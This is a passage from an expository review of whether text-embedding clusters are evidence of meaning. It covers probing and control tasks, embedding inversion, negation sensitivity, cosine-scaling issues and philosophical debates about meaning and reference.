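A constant difference between the two kinds of vector could explain this. Suppose the average is (10, 0, s) and the special token is (0, 10, s), where s is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Their cosine is 0.01, but a probe that uses the third number works on both. Conversely, the vectors (10, 0, s) and (10, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0.995, but only the first contains s.

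The study shows that a cosine can be a poor guide to shared information. It does not show that either kind of vector would cluster badly, because a clustering test compares different sentences using one kind of vector, and anything that all the vectors have in common does not affect k-means. The study also left out models trained for sentence similarity.

Another reason for caution about RoBERTa's result is that the probe may have failed to learn, perhaps because the vectors differ too little for its training settings. The special token scored between 0.33 and 0.35 on most of the tasks about word forms. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 0.33 if these are balanced two-way tasks scored by the average F1 of the two classes. If the probe did fail, its low scores do not prove that the information is absent.

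### Reconstructing the text

If a program can reconstruct a text exactly from its embedding, the embedding must contain everything a reader could work out from the text, including its topic, stance and tense. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues built such a program, Vec2Text, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). It guesses the text from the embedding, embeds the guess, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the wording. It repeats the correction step up to 50 times, following several candidate texts at once.

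| Embedding model | Text | Reconstructed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |

On the Wikipedia texts, the first guesses had an average cosine of 0.91 with the originals, but none was exactly right. Much of the information about the exact wording must therefore lie in differences that would be negligible in a clustering test.

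Noise had a similar effect. Morris and colleagues found that adding a small amount of random noise made the embeddings only 2% worse for search but reduced the word overlap between the reconstructed and original text to 13% of its value without noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) later recovered considerable amounts of text from noisy embeddings with a program designed to account for the noise, which shows that the noise had not destroyed all the information.

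Text can also be recovered from newer commercial embeddings. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) trained Vec2Text for three embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, it reconstructed 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. These figures are not comparable with the 92%, because Vec2Text made at most five corrections here and followed only one candidate.

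Part of the success comes from the program's own knowledge of language. Many questions about health start with a phrase like "What are the symptoms of", which the program could produce with little help from the embedding. Names are harder to guess, so recovering them is better evidence that the embedding contains the information. Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of the full names in short extracts from clinical notes, in which other researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones.

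### What a probe can learn by itself

The usual objection to probes is that they may learn the task themselves instead of finding information that the model has organised. With embeddings of 768 numbers, a linear probe can nearly always fit any two-way labelling of up to 769 texts, even a random one. High accuracy on the training texts therefore doesn't show that the model has organised the information, so researchers have to test the probe on new texts.

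Testing on new texts is not always enough. A probe for parts of speech could memorise that "dog" is a noun and then give the right answer whenever "dog" appears in a new sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can achieve in this way. Their control task gives each word a random label and keeps it the same in every sentence, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

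selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

They tested this on ELMo, an early model that produces contextual embeddings.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the network does almost as well when the labels are meaningless, which means it has low selectivity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers cannot tell whether such a probe has relied on irrelevant features.

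Giving every example its own random label would not work as a control task, because nothing a probe memorised would apply to new examples, and even a very flexible probe would score at chance. Sun and colleagues' probes scored exactly 0.500 with shuffled labels, which helps to rule out errors in the procedure but does not measure how much the probes memorise. For a property such as formality, a better control would divide the 30 characters into two random classes and always keep each character in the same class. If a probe identified the random classes as accurately as the formal and informal ones, it might only be recognising the characters. For the Czech sentences, a tester could similarly give each original and all its versions the same random label.

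Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a good probe should be simple. Any probe gives a lower bound on the information in the embeddings:

I(X; L) ≥ H(L) − H_q(L | X)

The embeddings X contain at least H(L) − H_q(L | X) bits of information about the labels L, where H(L) is the entropy of the labels and H_q(L | X) is the probe's average error in bits when it predicts them from the embeddings. A probe with a smaller error gives a tighter bound, so "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) recommends using the most accurate probe available. The paper argues that learning the task is no different from finding the information.

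This is correct for information in the mathematical sense, but it means that saying an embedding contains some information claims very little. If no two texts have the same embedding, each embedding identifies its text and so contains everything that follows from the text. A random list of numbers assigned to each text would also identify it, though no probe could use those lists to label texts it had not seen. Pimentel and colleagues accept that embeddings cannot contain more information than the sentence itself, and they call for a better definition of how easily information can be extracted. A linear probe's accuracy on new texts is one practical measure of this ease.

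Control tasks rely on the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption after finding that selectivity ranked its probes in the opposite order to its other tests. Embeddings that make each word easy to identify also help a probe memorise the words' labels, so low selectivity may reflect the embeddings as well as the probe.

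### When clustering is the stricter test

K-means does not use labels, so it cannot memorise them. Its clusters usually match a category closely only if that category accounts for a large share of the distances between texts, whereas a probe needs only one direction that separates the category. Clustering is therefore the stricter test of whether an embedding space is organised by a category.

Organisation also matters in practice when people rely on closeness, for example to search a collection or browse texts without predefined categories. A probe that could identify the country 95% of the time would be little help to someone browsing news articles, because training it requires articles already labelled by country.

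Clustering is no better than probing at showing why embeddings match the labels. Country names or text length can produce good clusters as easily as they can improve a probe's results, so both tests need the same baselines. Clustering's advantage over probing also shrinks if the tester uses the labels to choose the layer or the pooling rule.

*DirectProbe* (2021) combines features of both tests by using the labels to form groups, then measuring the distances between the groups without training a classifier. It reports that classifiers can do better when the groups are further apart, which suggests that embeddings containing a kind of information are often also organised by it.

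Clustering can find a property that a linear probe misses. Suppose a green party supports closing the city centre to cars and opposes nuclear power, and a rival party takes the opposite position on both. In the example, the green party's texts are at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and its rival's are at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). No straight line separates the parties, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly. K-means with two groups also fails to separate them, but with four groups, each group contains texts from only one party. A probe with a hidden layer could also learn this combination of topic and position, though a control task would be needed to check whether it was memorising.

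## When similar vectors differ in meaning

Clustering can also group together texts that differ in meaning. "The court upheld the ban" and "The court did not uphold the ban" contradict each other, yet many embedding models give them very similar vectors. Grouping them is correct if the labels are topics, but wrong if the labels record what each text asserts. A model can therefore score well on topic labels and still fail to separate sentences like these.

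### Negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a negation. People rated the paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", as 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the original. The table shows the cosines for five of the nine models.

| Model | Original and paraphrase | Original and negation |
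|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The negation was closer than the paraphrase in eight of the nine models, and multilingual-e5 had a tie.

Cao then used a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair. Cao averaged the results over the models.

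| Human rating of the pair | Negation was closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

A sentence should be closer to its negation than to a sentence on an unrelated subject, because the negation at least concerns the same thing. The 23% for nearly equivalent sentences is harder to defend. Cao concludes that the models give a sentence and its negation about the same similarity as a pair rated 0.6 to 0.8, a range for sentences that roughly agree but differ in some details. Nobody rated the negated pairs, so it is unclear how much lower people would have scored them.

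*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that MPNet's embeddings of "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" have a cosine similarity of 0.81. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" is only 0.78. Clustering these sentences by cosine similarity would tend to join the contradictory pair before adding the third sentence.

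### Antonyms, exchanged roles and small factual changes

Shared words explain much of the similarity between the vectors of sentences that differ in meaning. Suppose every word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and a sentence embedding is the average of its words' vectors. If two sentences each have ten distinct words and share nine, their cosine is 0.9, whatever the tenth word is. A ten-word paraphrase that shares only three words with the original has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Two texts that each have 100 distinct words and differ in only one, such as a number or a date, have a cosine of 0.99.

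Antonyms make the problem worse because they occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. If the two words that differ have a cosine of 0.6 instead of 0, the cosine of the ten-word sentences rises from 0.9 to 0.96. Swapping the subject and object leaves the cosine at 1, because averaging static vectors loses word order. Contextual embeddings can reflect a "not" or a change of order. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of word overlap. The two best of nine encoder configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time.

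Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, tested four kinds of change on newer models. A program converts an English sentence into a graph of its events and the role each participant plays, changes one thing in the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. The change is one of these:

- adding a negation
- exchanging the one who acts and the one acted on
- replacing a word with its antonym
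- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird"

The model then has to place a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version. Guessing would be right half the time. The test covers more than 275 languages.

Negation was the easiest of the four changes in all three text collections. The other three were about equally hard. A study that tests only negation may therefore overstate how sensitive a model is to meaning.

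However, some of the altered sentences differ from the originals in more than the intended way. One exchange of roles turned a sentence about a team looking for an effect of tidal forces into one about a tide that looks at effects. The extra difference should have made the altered sentence easier to reject. A separate problem affects the pairs that replace a word with a more general one, because the filter meant to remove failed edits tends to remove correct examples. The program discarded a pair if a separate model gave at least an 80% probability that one sentence followed from the other, but "A bird is swimming" does follow from "A penguin is swimming". In one collection, 216 pairs of this kind remained, compared with 558 for negation.

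Longer texts were harder too. In one collection, where the program had altered only one sentence in each paragraph, scores were 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. This fits the averaging example, since one change affects the average less when there are more words.

Models that clustered well did not always do well on this test. LaBSE, which clustered slightly worse than BERT on the original MTEB, chose correctly 87.9% of the time and came second of 17 models. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, one of the better small models on MTEB's current clustering tasks, came last with 69.1%. Much of this gap may reflect how well the models handle the languages rather than how sensitive they are to meaning, because LaBSE was trained to match translations and many of the languages are rare. Larger Qwen3 models did better, but the one with 8 billion parameters still reached only 80.1%.

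Older models had similar trouble within English. *ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) checked 13 models against five expectations. For example, a sentence should be closer to its paraphrase than to a copy with an antonym or some words swapped. No model met all five, though most did well on a standard benchmark of classification tasks. The researchers chose how much closer the paraphrase had to be, so a model could fail by a margin that people would not care about.

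### Remedies for negation

One remedy is to train the model further on negated sentences. For each of about 31,000 sentences, Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions and two hedged ones, such as "I will probably go to school". Training moved MPNet's embedding of each original closer to the hedged versions and further from the negated ones. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine with the "no doubt" sentence was 0.85 after training.

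| Test | MPNet | After training |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: searches that differ by a negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: searches that exclude something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| MTEB classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| MTEB search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| MTEB clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |

On NevIR, a model has to rank two documents correctly for each of two contrasting searches, and random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. MPNet did much worse than that because it tended to rank the same document first for both searches.

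Truong and colleagues describe the general results as competitive, since the average over all 56 MTEB datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. But clustering fell by 6.8 points, a substantial loss. It could mean that embeddings trained to represent negation represent topic less well. Search also got much worse, though, so the model may instead have lost some of what it learned in earlier training. A useful control would be to train on the same original sentences with unrelated sentences in place of the negations. If clustering fell as far, negation would not be the cause.

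Cao avoids this risk by leaving the model unchanged and giving more weight to some of the numbers in its embeddings. The method needs examples that consist of a text, a paraphrase and a negation. For each position k in the vector, it calculates how much that position adds to the cosine with the paraphrase, minus how much it adds to the cosine with the negation. Averaging this difference over the examples, and dividing by the largest average, gives v_k. The weight of the position is:

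w_k = e^(a v_k) / Σ_i e^(a v_i)

The setting a controls how much more weight the method gives to positions that help. With a = 2, a position with v_k = 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with v_k = 0.

| Task | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a paraphrase over a simple negation | 8 general embedding models | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| SemAntoNeg, with weights from simple negations | the same 8 | 58.6% | 61.0% |
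| SemAntoNeg, with weights from 200 of its own examples | the same 8 | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| SemAntoNeg, with weights from 200 of its own examples | 3 built on large language models | 65.1% | 77.0% |

SemAntoNeg is a harder test in which a negation and an antonym can cancel each other out, as in "not unhappy". The model has to pick the right paraphrase from three options. Before weighting, MPNet scored 31.3%, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

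Rescaling the numbers in an embedding cannot add information about the text, as in the stance example in the previous section. The improvement therefore shows that the embeddings already contained information about negation, but this information had little effect on distance. Weights learned from simple negations helped much less on SemAntoNeg than weights learned from SemAntoNeg examples, so part of what the method learns is probably specific to one kind of test.

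Cao recommends keeping the unweighted embeddings for clustering by topic. This avoids the loss seen with MPNet, but the tester must decide in advance whether negation matters. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Similarity Is Not Logic* that, in models that match text with images, negation changes the text's vector but barely changes which images rank highest, even after further training on negation.

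### Clustering and altered documents in *SAGE*

Results from *SAGE* raise the question of whether good clustering comes at the expense of sensitivity to meaning. Goel and colleagues compared five embedding models with four older measures on five tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. Of the older measures, Jaccard similarity is the share of distinct tokens that two texts have in common. BM25 and ROUGE also count shared words, and the Levenshtein ratio is based on the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other.

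| Model or measure | Clustering | Ranking edits | Human preference | Amount of change | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.483 | 0.011 | 0.654 | 0.794 | 0.426 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.443 | 0.243 | 0.682 | 0.794 | 0.457 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.397 | 0.229 | 0.668 | 0.757 | 0.411 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.396 | 0.070 | 0.648 | 0.789 | 0.389 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.387 | 0.319 | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.417 |
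| BM25 | 0.209 | 0.283 | 0.591 | 0.673 | 0.240 |
| Jaccard | 0.191 | 0.163 | 0.577 | 0.905 | 0.280 |
| ROUGE | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.568 | 0.875 | 0.200 |
| Levenshtein | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.532 | 0.857 | 0.160 |

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was the best at clustering and by far the worst at ranking edits. The clustering labels are the original MTEB's topics.

The ranking task uses biomedical papers, news articles and US bills, each with a summary. Goel and colleagues made six altered copies of every document. Three edits are meant to be harmless: putting a quarter of the characters in capitals, deleting every tenth character, and replacing e, i, a and o with digits. The other three are meant to change the meaning: shuffling the sentences, shuffling all the words, and adding or removing negations. Under a good measure, the summary should be further from the original than every harmless copy,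 but closer than every meaning-changing copy.

The paper defines the score in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of documents with the whole ranking right. In the appendix, it is the average success rate on three comparisons: harmless copies against the summary, the summary against meaning-changing copies, and harmless copies against meaning-changing copies. The results fit the appendix's definition better. The Levenshtein ratio scored between 0.331 and 0.335 on all three collections, as expected if it nearly always passed one comparison and failed the other two. It could hardly get the whole ranking right a third of the time, because a document with a few negations changed keeps almost all its characters and should look far more similar to the original than a summary does.

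If the appendix is right, text-embedding-3-small passed each comparison for at most about 3% of documents. For nearly every document, at least one harmless copy was further from the original than the summary was. The score of 0.011 therefore reflects the model's sensitivity to spelling as well as its insensitivity to meaning. Writing "meaning" as "m34n1ng" probably splits it into a combination of tokens that the model has rarely seen.

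Topic clustering can reward the behaviour that the ranking task penalises. A news report about an election has the same topic after someone shuffles its sentences or adds a "not". An embedding that ignores these changes keeps every copy in the right group, while one that reacts strongly might move a copy to another. Sensitivity to spelling lowers a model's clustering score only slightly, because most of the benchmark's texts have ordinary spelling. Some of the failures counted by the ranking task are also debatable, since a report with its sentences reordered still states mostly the same facts.

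There is little evidence that models must do worse on one task to do better on the other. The larger OpenAI model came second among the embedding models on both. Across all five embedding models, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.6, but it weakens to −0.2 without text-embedding-3-small. Five models are also too few to establish a pattern.

The task on the amount of change seems to show that Jaccard similarity tracks changes better than any embedding model. Goel and colleagues inserted filler text or removed part of a document and compared the measured similarity with a target. If p is the size of the change relative to the original, the target is:

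1 − p / (1 + p) = 1 / (1 + p)

For insertions, this is almost the definition of Jaccard similarity. If a text has n distinct tokens and someone adds pn new ones, the two versions share n of n + pn distinct tokens, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/(1 + p). Jaccard's lead was therefore largely a result of how the test was defined. For removals, where the two formulas differ, Jaccard averaged 0.85 and Cohere's embed-v4.0 averaged 0.87.

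The embedding models were better than the older measures at predicting how people judge summaries, and at finding the right document after the researchers added 18 damaged copies of each document to the collection.

### Cosines that depend on scale

A more basic objection is that some models' cosines are partly arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies models that recommend items such as films. These models give every viewer and film a vector, and predict a viewer's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors. In the invented example below, halving the second number in each film's vector and doubling the second number in the viewer's leaves the predictions unchanged.

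| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Film A | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Film B | (1, −1) | (1, −0.5) |
| Viewer | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Predicted interest in A | 5 | 5 |
| Predicted interest in B | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine between A and B | 0 | 0.6 |
| Distance between A and B | 2 | 1 |

If training optimizes only for accurate predictions, both versions are equally good solutions. Yet the films are unrelated in one version and fairly similar in the other. K-means has the same problem because the distance between the films also changes.

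Most models of this kind also have a penalty that discourages large numbers. Steck and colleagues show that the vectors can still be rescaled without changing the predictions if the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, but not if it applies to each set separately. In an extreme case of the first type, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three scalings of the same trained model gave the same predictions but very different similarities between items.

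The proof covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. In principle, word2vec's vectors can also be rescaled without changing its predictions. These depend only on the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's, so stretching a dimension in one can be offset by shrinking it in the other. In practice, the starting vectors and the training procedure determine the scaling, which may not be the best one for measuring similarity even if the predictions are accurate.

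The usual reply is that most sentence-embedding models learn from cosines directly, which Steck and colleagues themselves suggest as a remedy. You gives the typical training loss for a text u and its partner v:

L = −log [ e^(cos(u, v)/τ) / Σ_i e^(cos(u, v_i)/τ) ]

The sum covers the partner and the unrelated texts in the comparison, and τ controls how much small differences in cosine affect the loss. Suppose τ is 1, the partner has a cosine of 1, and there is one unrelated text. If a change of scale raises the unrelated text's cosine from 0 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.51. The loss would therefore penalize a change that made no difference to the film model. Rescaling vectors to length 1 only after training does not add this penalty, so the films' cosine could still be either 0 or 0.6.

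The reply holds for the problem of arbitrary scaling, but it has two limits. Adding the same amount to every cosine in the formula leaves the loss unchanged, so training constrains the differences between cosines better than their general level. This may help explain why the average cosine between random sentences varies so much between models.

The other limit is that the loss only separates texts that training treats as unrelated. If training never contrasts a sentence with its negation, little pushes their embeddings apart. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone et al., 2025) tested this with sentences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote around 1,200 chosen words. Replacing a word with its antonym or adding a negation moved the embeddings less than the researchers expected in every model, including SimCSE, which is trained with cosines. The researchers suggest that the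 high word overlap was responsible. Truong and colleagues also trained with cosines, but they trained the model to move sentences away from their negations, and the cosine for the hoax sentence fell by more than half. Training with cosines makes them less arbitrary, but what they measure still depends on the training pairs.

### Frequent words

Cosine may also understate similarity for frequent words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took pairs of sentences that share a word, labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both, and compared the word's two contextual embeddings from BERT. More frequent words had lower cosines, even after allowing for the number of meanings and the part of speech.

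They counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above about 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on the training pairs. Among the most frequent tenth of the words, only 25% of pairs were above this cutoff, although 54% were labeled as having the same meaning. K-means might therefore put uses of a frequent word into different groups even when they have the same meaning.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cause is the wider spread of frequent words' embeddings. They took ten uses of each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing their embeddings. This radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Correcting for frequency by adding it to a formula that predicts people's similarity ratings from cosines raised the variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

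A 2025 review of cosine similarity by You repeats the finding but attributes it to smaller angles between frequent words. Smaller angles would raise the cosine, so the wider spread is the better explanation. The review also cites later work in which the embeddings of some larger models were spread almost evenly over all directions. The effect may therefore be weaker or stronger in current models than in BERT, so anyone who clusters the uses of single words should measure it again.

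### A check with minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ in one small respect, such as a negation. To find out whether clusters reflect such differences, a tester can add minimal pairs to the test set:

1. Choose about 100 texts from the test set. For each one, write a paraphrase and an altered copy that changes one thing: a negation, an antonym, the roles or a number.
2. Add the new texts to the collection and repeat the clustering with the same settings.
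3. Count how many altered copies end up in a different group from their original, and how many paraphrases do.

If the altered copies leave their original's group no more often than the paraphrases do, there is no evidence that the clusters reflect the change in meaning. The tester should count each kind of change separately, because a model that detects negation may still fail to detect exchanged roles.

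With only a few broad groups, nearly all the copies will stay in the same group as their originals, as they should if the groups represent topics. A stricter test is whether the embeddings can separate opposite claims about the same topic at all. For each of 20 statements, the tester writes three sentences that assert it and three that deny it, as in this example.

| The bridge is safe | The bridge is not safe |
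|---|---|
| The bridge is safe. | The bridge is unsafe. |
| Drivers can cross the bridge without danger. | Drivers risk injury when they cross the bridge. |
| The bridge is not dangerous. | The bridge is not safe. |

The word "not" appears in both groups, so its presence does not show which group a sentence belongs to. The tester then runs k-means with two clusters on each set of six sentences and counts the sets it divides correctly. A random even split is right one time in ten, so chance would produce at most about two correct sets out of 20 on average, and five or more only about 4% of the time.

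If k-means groups few sets correctly, the tester can check the distances directly, much as Michail and colleagues do, by counting how often a sentence is closer to one with the same claim than to one with the opposite claim. A result well above chance would mean that the embeddings reflect the difference in claims, but too weakly for k-means to find it among the differences in wording. Running both the clustering and the distance check on plain word counts can help show whether a word that the sentences on one side happen to share could explain the results.

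## Whether embedding clusters are evidence of meaning

Even if clusters pass all the checks in the earlier sections, whether they are evidence of meaning depends on what meaning is. Linguists and philosophers were disputing that long before language models existed.

### Meaning as a pattern of use

Zellig Harris, one of the linguists behind the distributional hypothesis, wrote that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". On his view, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" are near-synonyms because either can replace the other in most sentences. But as Sahlgren (2008) notes in *The distributional hypothesis*, Harris accepted that linguists cannot fully define a word's meaning by the words that occur with it.

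Sahlgren traces the idea back to Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word's value comes from how it differs from the other words in its language. French "mouton" and English "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but they differ in value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. Embeddings suit this view because a vector is informative only in relation to other vectors. Sahlgren concludes that distributional models capture the meanings "in the text", not those in people's heads or in the world. Some object that such models leave out the world. He calls this objection irrelevant because a structuralist account of language contains no meanings except relations between words, but that reply works only for people who already accept the structuralist account.

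Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, distinguishes weak and strong versions of the distributional hypothesis. In the weak version, meaning influences which words occur together, so patterns of use are evidence about meaning, whatever meaning is. In the strong version, meeting a word in many contexts helps form the representation of its meaning in a person's mind. A clustering test can support the weak version, because if groups derived from text alone match categories that people drew up independently, the patterns of use must reflect something about those categories. The strong version needs evidence about how people learn words, which tests of a model's vectors cannot provide.

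The philosopher David Lewis stated the classic objection in 1972: "Semantics with no treatment of truth-conditions is not semantics." He meant that a theory of meaning has to explain what the world must be like for a sentence to be true. Lenci replies with the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential competence, which is knowing how a word connects with other words (for example, that cats are animals), and referential competence, which is knowing how to apply the word to things. Someone who has read many pages about aardvarks may have plenty of inferential competence and still fail to recognise an aardvark in a zoo. Lenci argues that patterns of use can explain part of inferential competence, and that text probably matters most for abstract words.

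Clusters reveal only a little even about inferential competence. "John drives a car" implies that he drives a vehicle but not that he drives a van, and driving a vehicle does not imply driving a car. Yet all three nouns could easily share a cluster. The distance between "car" and "vehicle" is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show that the inference works in only one.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

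Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the opposing case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that a model trained only on form, the sequence of symbols, cannot learn this relation.

Bender and Koller's best-known argument is a thought experiment about an octopus that listens in on messages between two people. It learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then poses as one of the two. But it could not pick out a coconut, however well it predicted the word, because it has never connected the word with the object. It also could not help if the other person asked how to fight off a bear with sticks.

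A clean cluster of fruit words that includes "coconut" does not count against this argument. The octopus could learn that people write about coconuts and mangoes in similar ways without knowing what either one is.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) objects that Bender and Koller treat understanding as a single thing. It distinguishes four kinds, which the table illustrates with the word "door". The last column shows how a clustering test bears on each.

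| Kind of understanding | Example | What word clusters can show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Using "door" correctly and replacing it with similar words | Whether similar words have similar vectors |
| Referential | Pointing to a door | Nothing directly |
| Social | Realising that someone with a heavy load who calls "Door!" wants help | Nothing directly |
| Performative | Opening the door | Nothing directly |

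Sahlgren and Carlsson also consider an octopus that had spent 20 years connected to a transatlantic internet cable. They think it might well give a sensible answer about the bear, though it still could not recognise one. Chatbots now routinely answer such questions, so the bear example was a poor guide to what models can learn from enough text. The coconut example supports Bender and Koller better. Many current models can identify a coconut in a photograph, but they learned to do so from images, which is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument about training on text alone.

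Sahlgren and Carlsson object that Bender and Koller's definition, which relies on intentions, might credit a scripted chatbot with more understanding than a language model that reads almost as well as a person. A chatbot that calls a restaurant to book a table has a goal and sorts the other person's replies by intention. This objection is not very strong, because sorting replies into a fixed list falls far short of working out what a speaker means.

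### Meaning as relations between internal states

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" has no object anyone could point to, and an "aphid-sized accordion" does not exist, but people understand both. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, though people once used the terms without knowing this. A postage stamp could be made of glass or consist of a code on a screen. It is a stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery.

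"Meaning without reference in large language models" (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. On this view, reference is one aspect of a concept's role, important for some words and absent for others. If so, researchers can't tell whether a model has meanings from its design or training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

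The view that meaning consists in relations between internal states gives clusters the most weight, because distances between embeddings are such relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, and work in which a few examples linking words to the world were enough to align the remaining words with it.

For example, suppose the vectors for "red" and "orange" are 2 apart, those for "orange" and "yellow" are 1 apart, and those for "red" and "yellow" are 3 apart. If the colours differ in the same proportions, only one of the six ways to pair the words with the colours preserves them. Now suppose that "elm" and "beech" are 1 apart and each is 2 from "oak". Swapping "elm" and "beech" changes none of the distances, so the vectors alone are not enough to determine which of the two words refers to which tree, but pointing to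 one elm would be enough.

Bender and Koller's side has a good answer even to the colour example. Pairing words with colours requires access to the colours, which a model trained only on text lacks. Similar relations among words and among the things they name make it easier to connect words with the world, but something else has to connect them.

Cluster membership also captures only a small part of a conceptual role. A group containing "stamp", "letter" and "delivery" does not show that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter. People also do not form all their categories by similarity. Piantadosi and Hill repeat an example about Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. "Prime numbers or apples" sounds arbitrary until one learns that these are Wilma's favourite subjects of conversation. General-purpose embeddings are unlikely to put prime numbers and apples in one cluster,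 but that would not show that a model cannot understand the category.

Piantadosi and Hill regard whether models acquire conceptual roles from text as an empirical question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar position to Ellie Pavlick, who argues that researchers should study the representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. Clustering can help by showing that certain relations are present, but it cannot show that those relations are enough for meaning, which is what the two sides disagree about. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of researchers in language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

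### Reference through a word's history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that meaning requires reference but deny that reference requires contact with the object. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a false sentence crediting him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. The name still refers to Peano because Luke took it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody.

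A language model's training texts also have a history of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no experience of the things they name. This approach, called externalism, separates reference from anything a clustering test can measure, as two imagined cases show. The first comes from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. In this version, its people know no chemistry and have written exactly the same texts as we have.

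| Case | Training texts | Clusters | What the word refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" on Twin Earth | the same as ours | the same | a different liquid |
| "Peano" in texts that credit him with Gödel's proof | different from ours | probably different | the same man |

Suppose two communities produce identical texts but use "water" for different liquids. Models trained in exactly the same way on those texts would have identical vectors, even though the word refers to a different liquid in each community. Or suppose writers began crediting Peano with the incompleteness theorems. The vector for "Peano" would probably move closer to words about incompleteness, but the name would still refer to Peano. If externalism is right, clusters cannot establish what a word refers to, even if they are perfect, and poor clusters cannot show that a word fails to refer.

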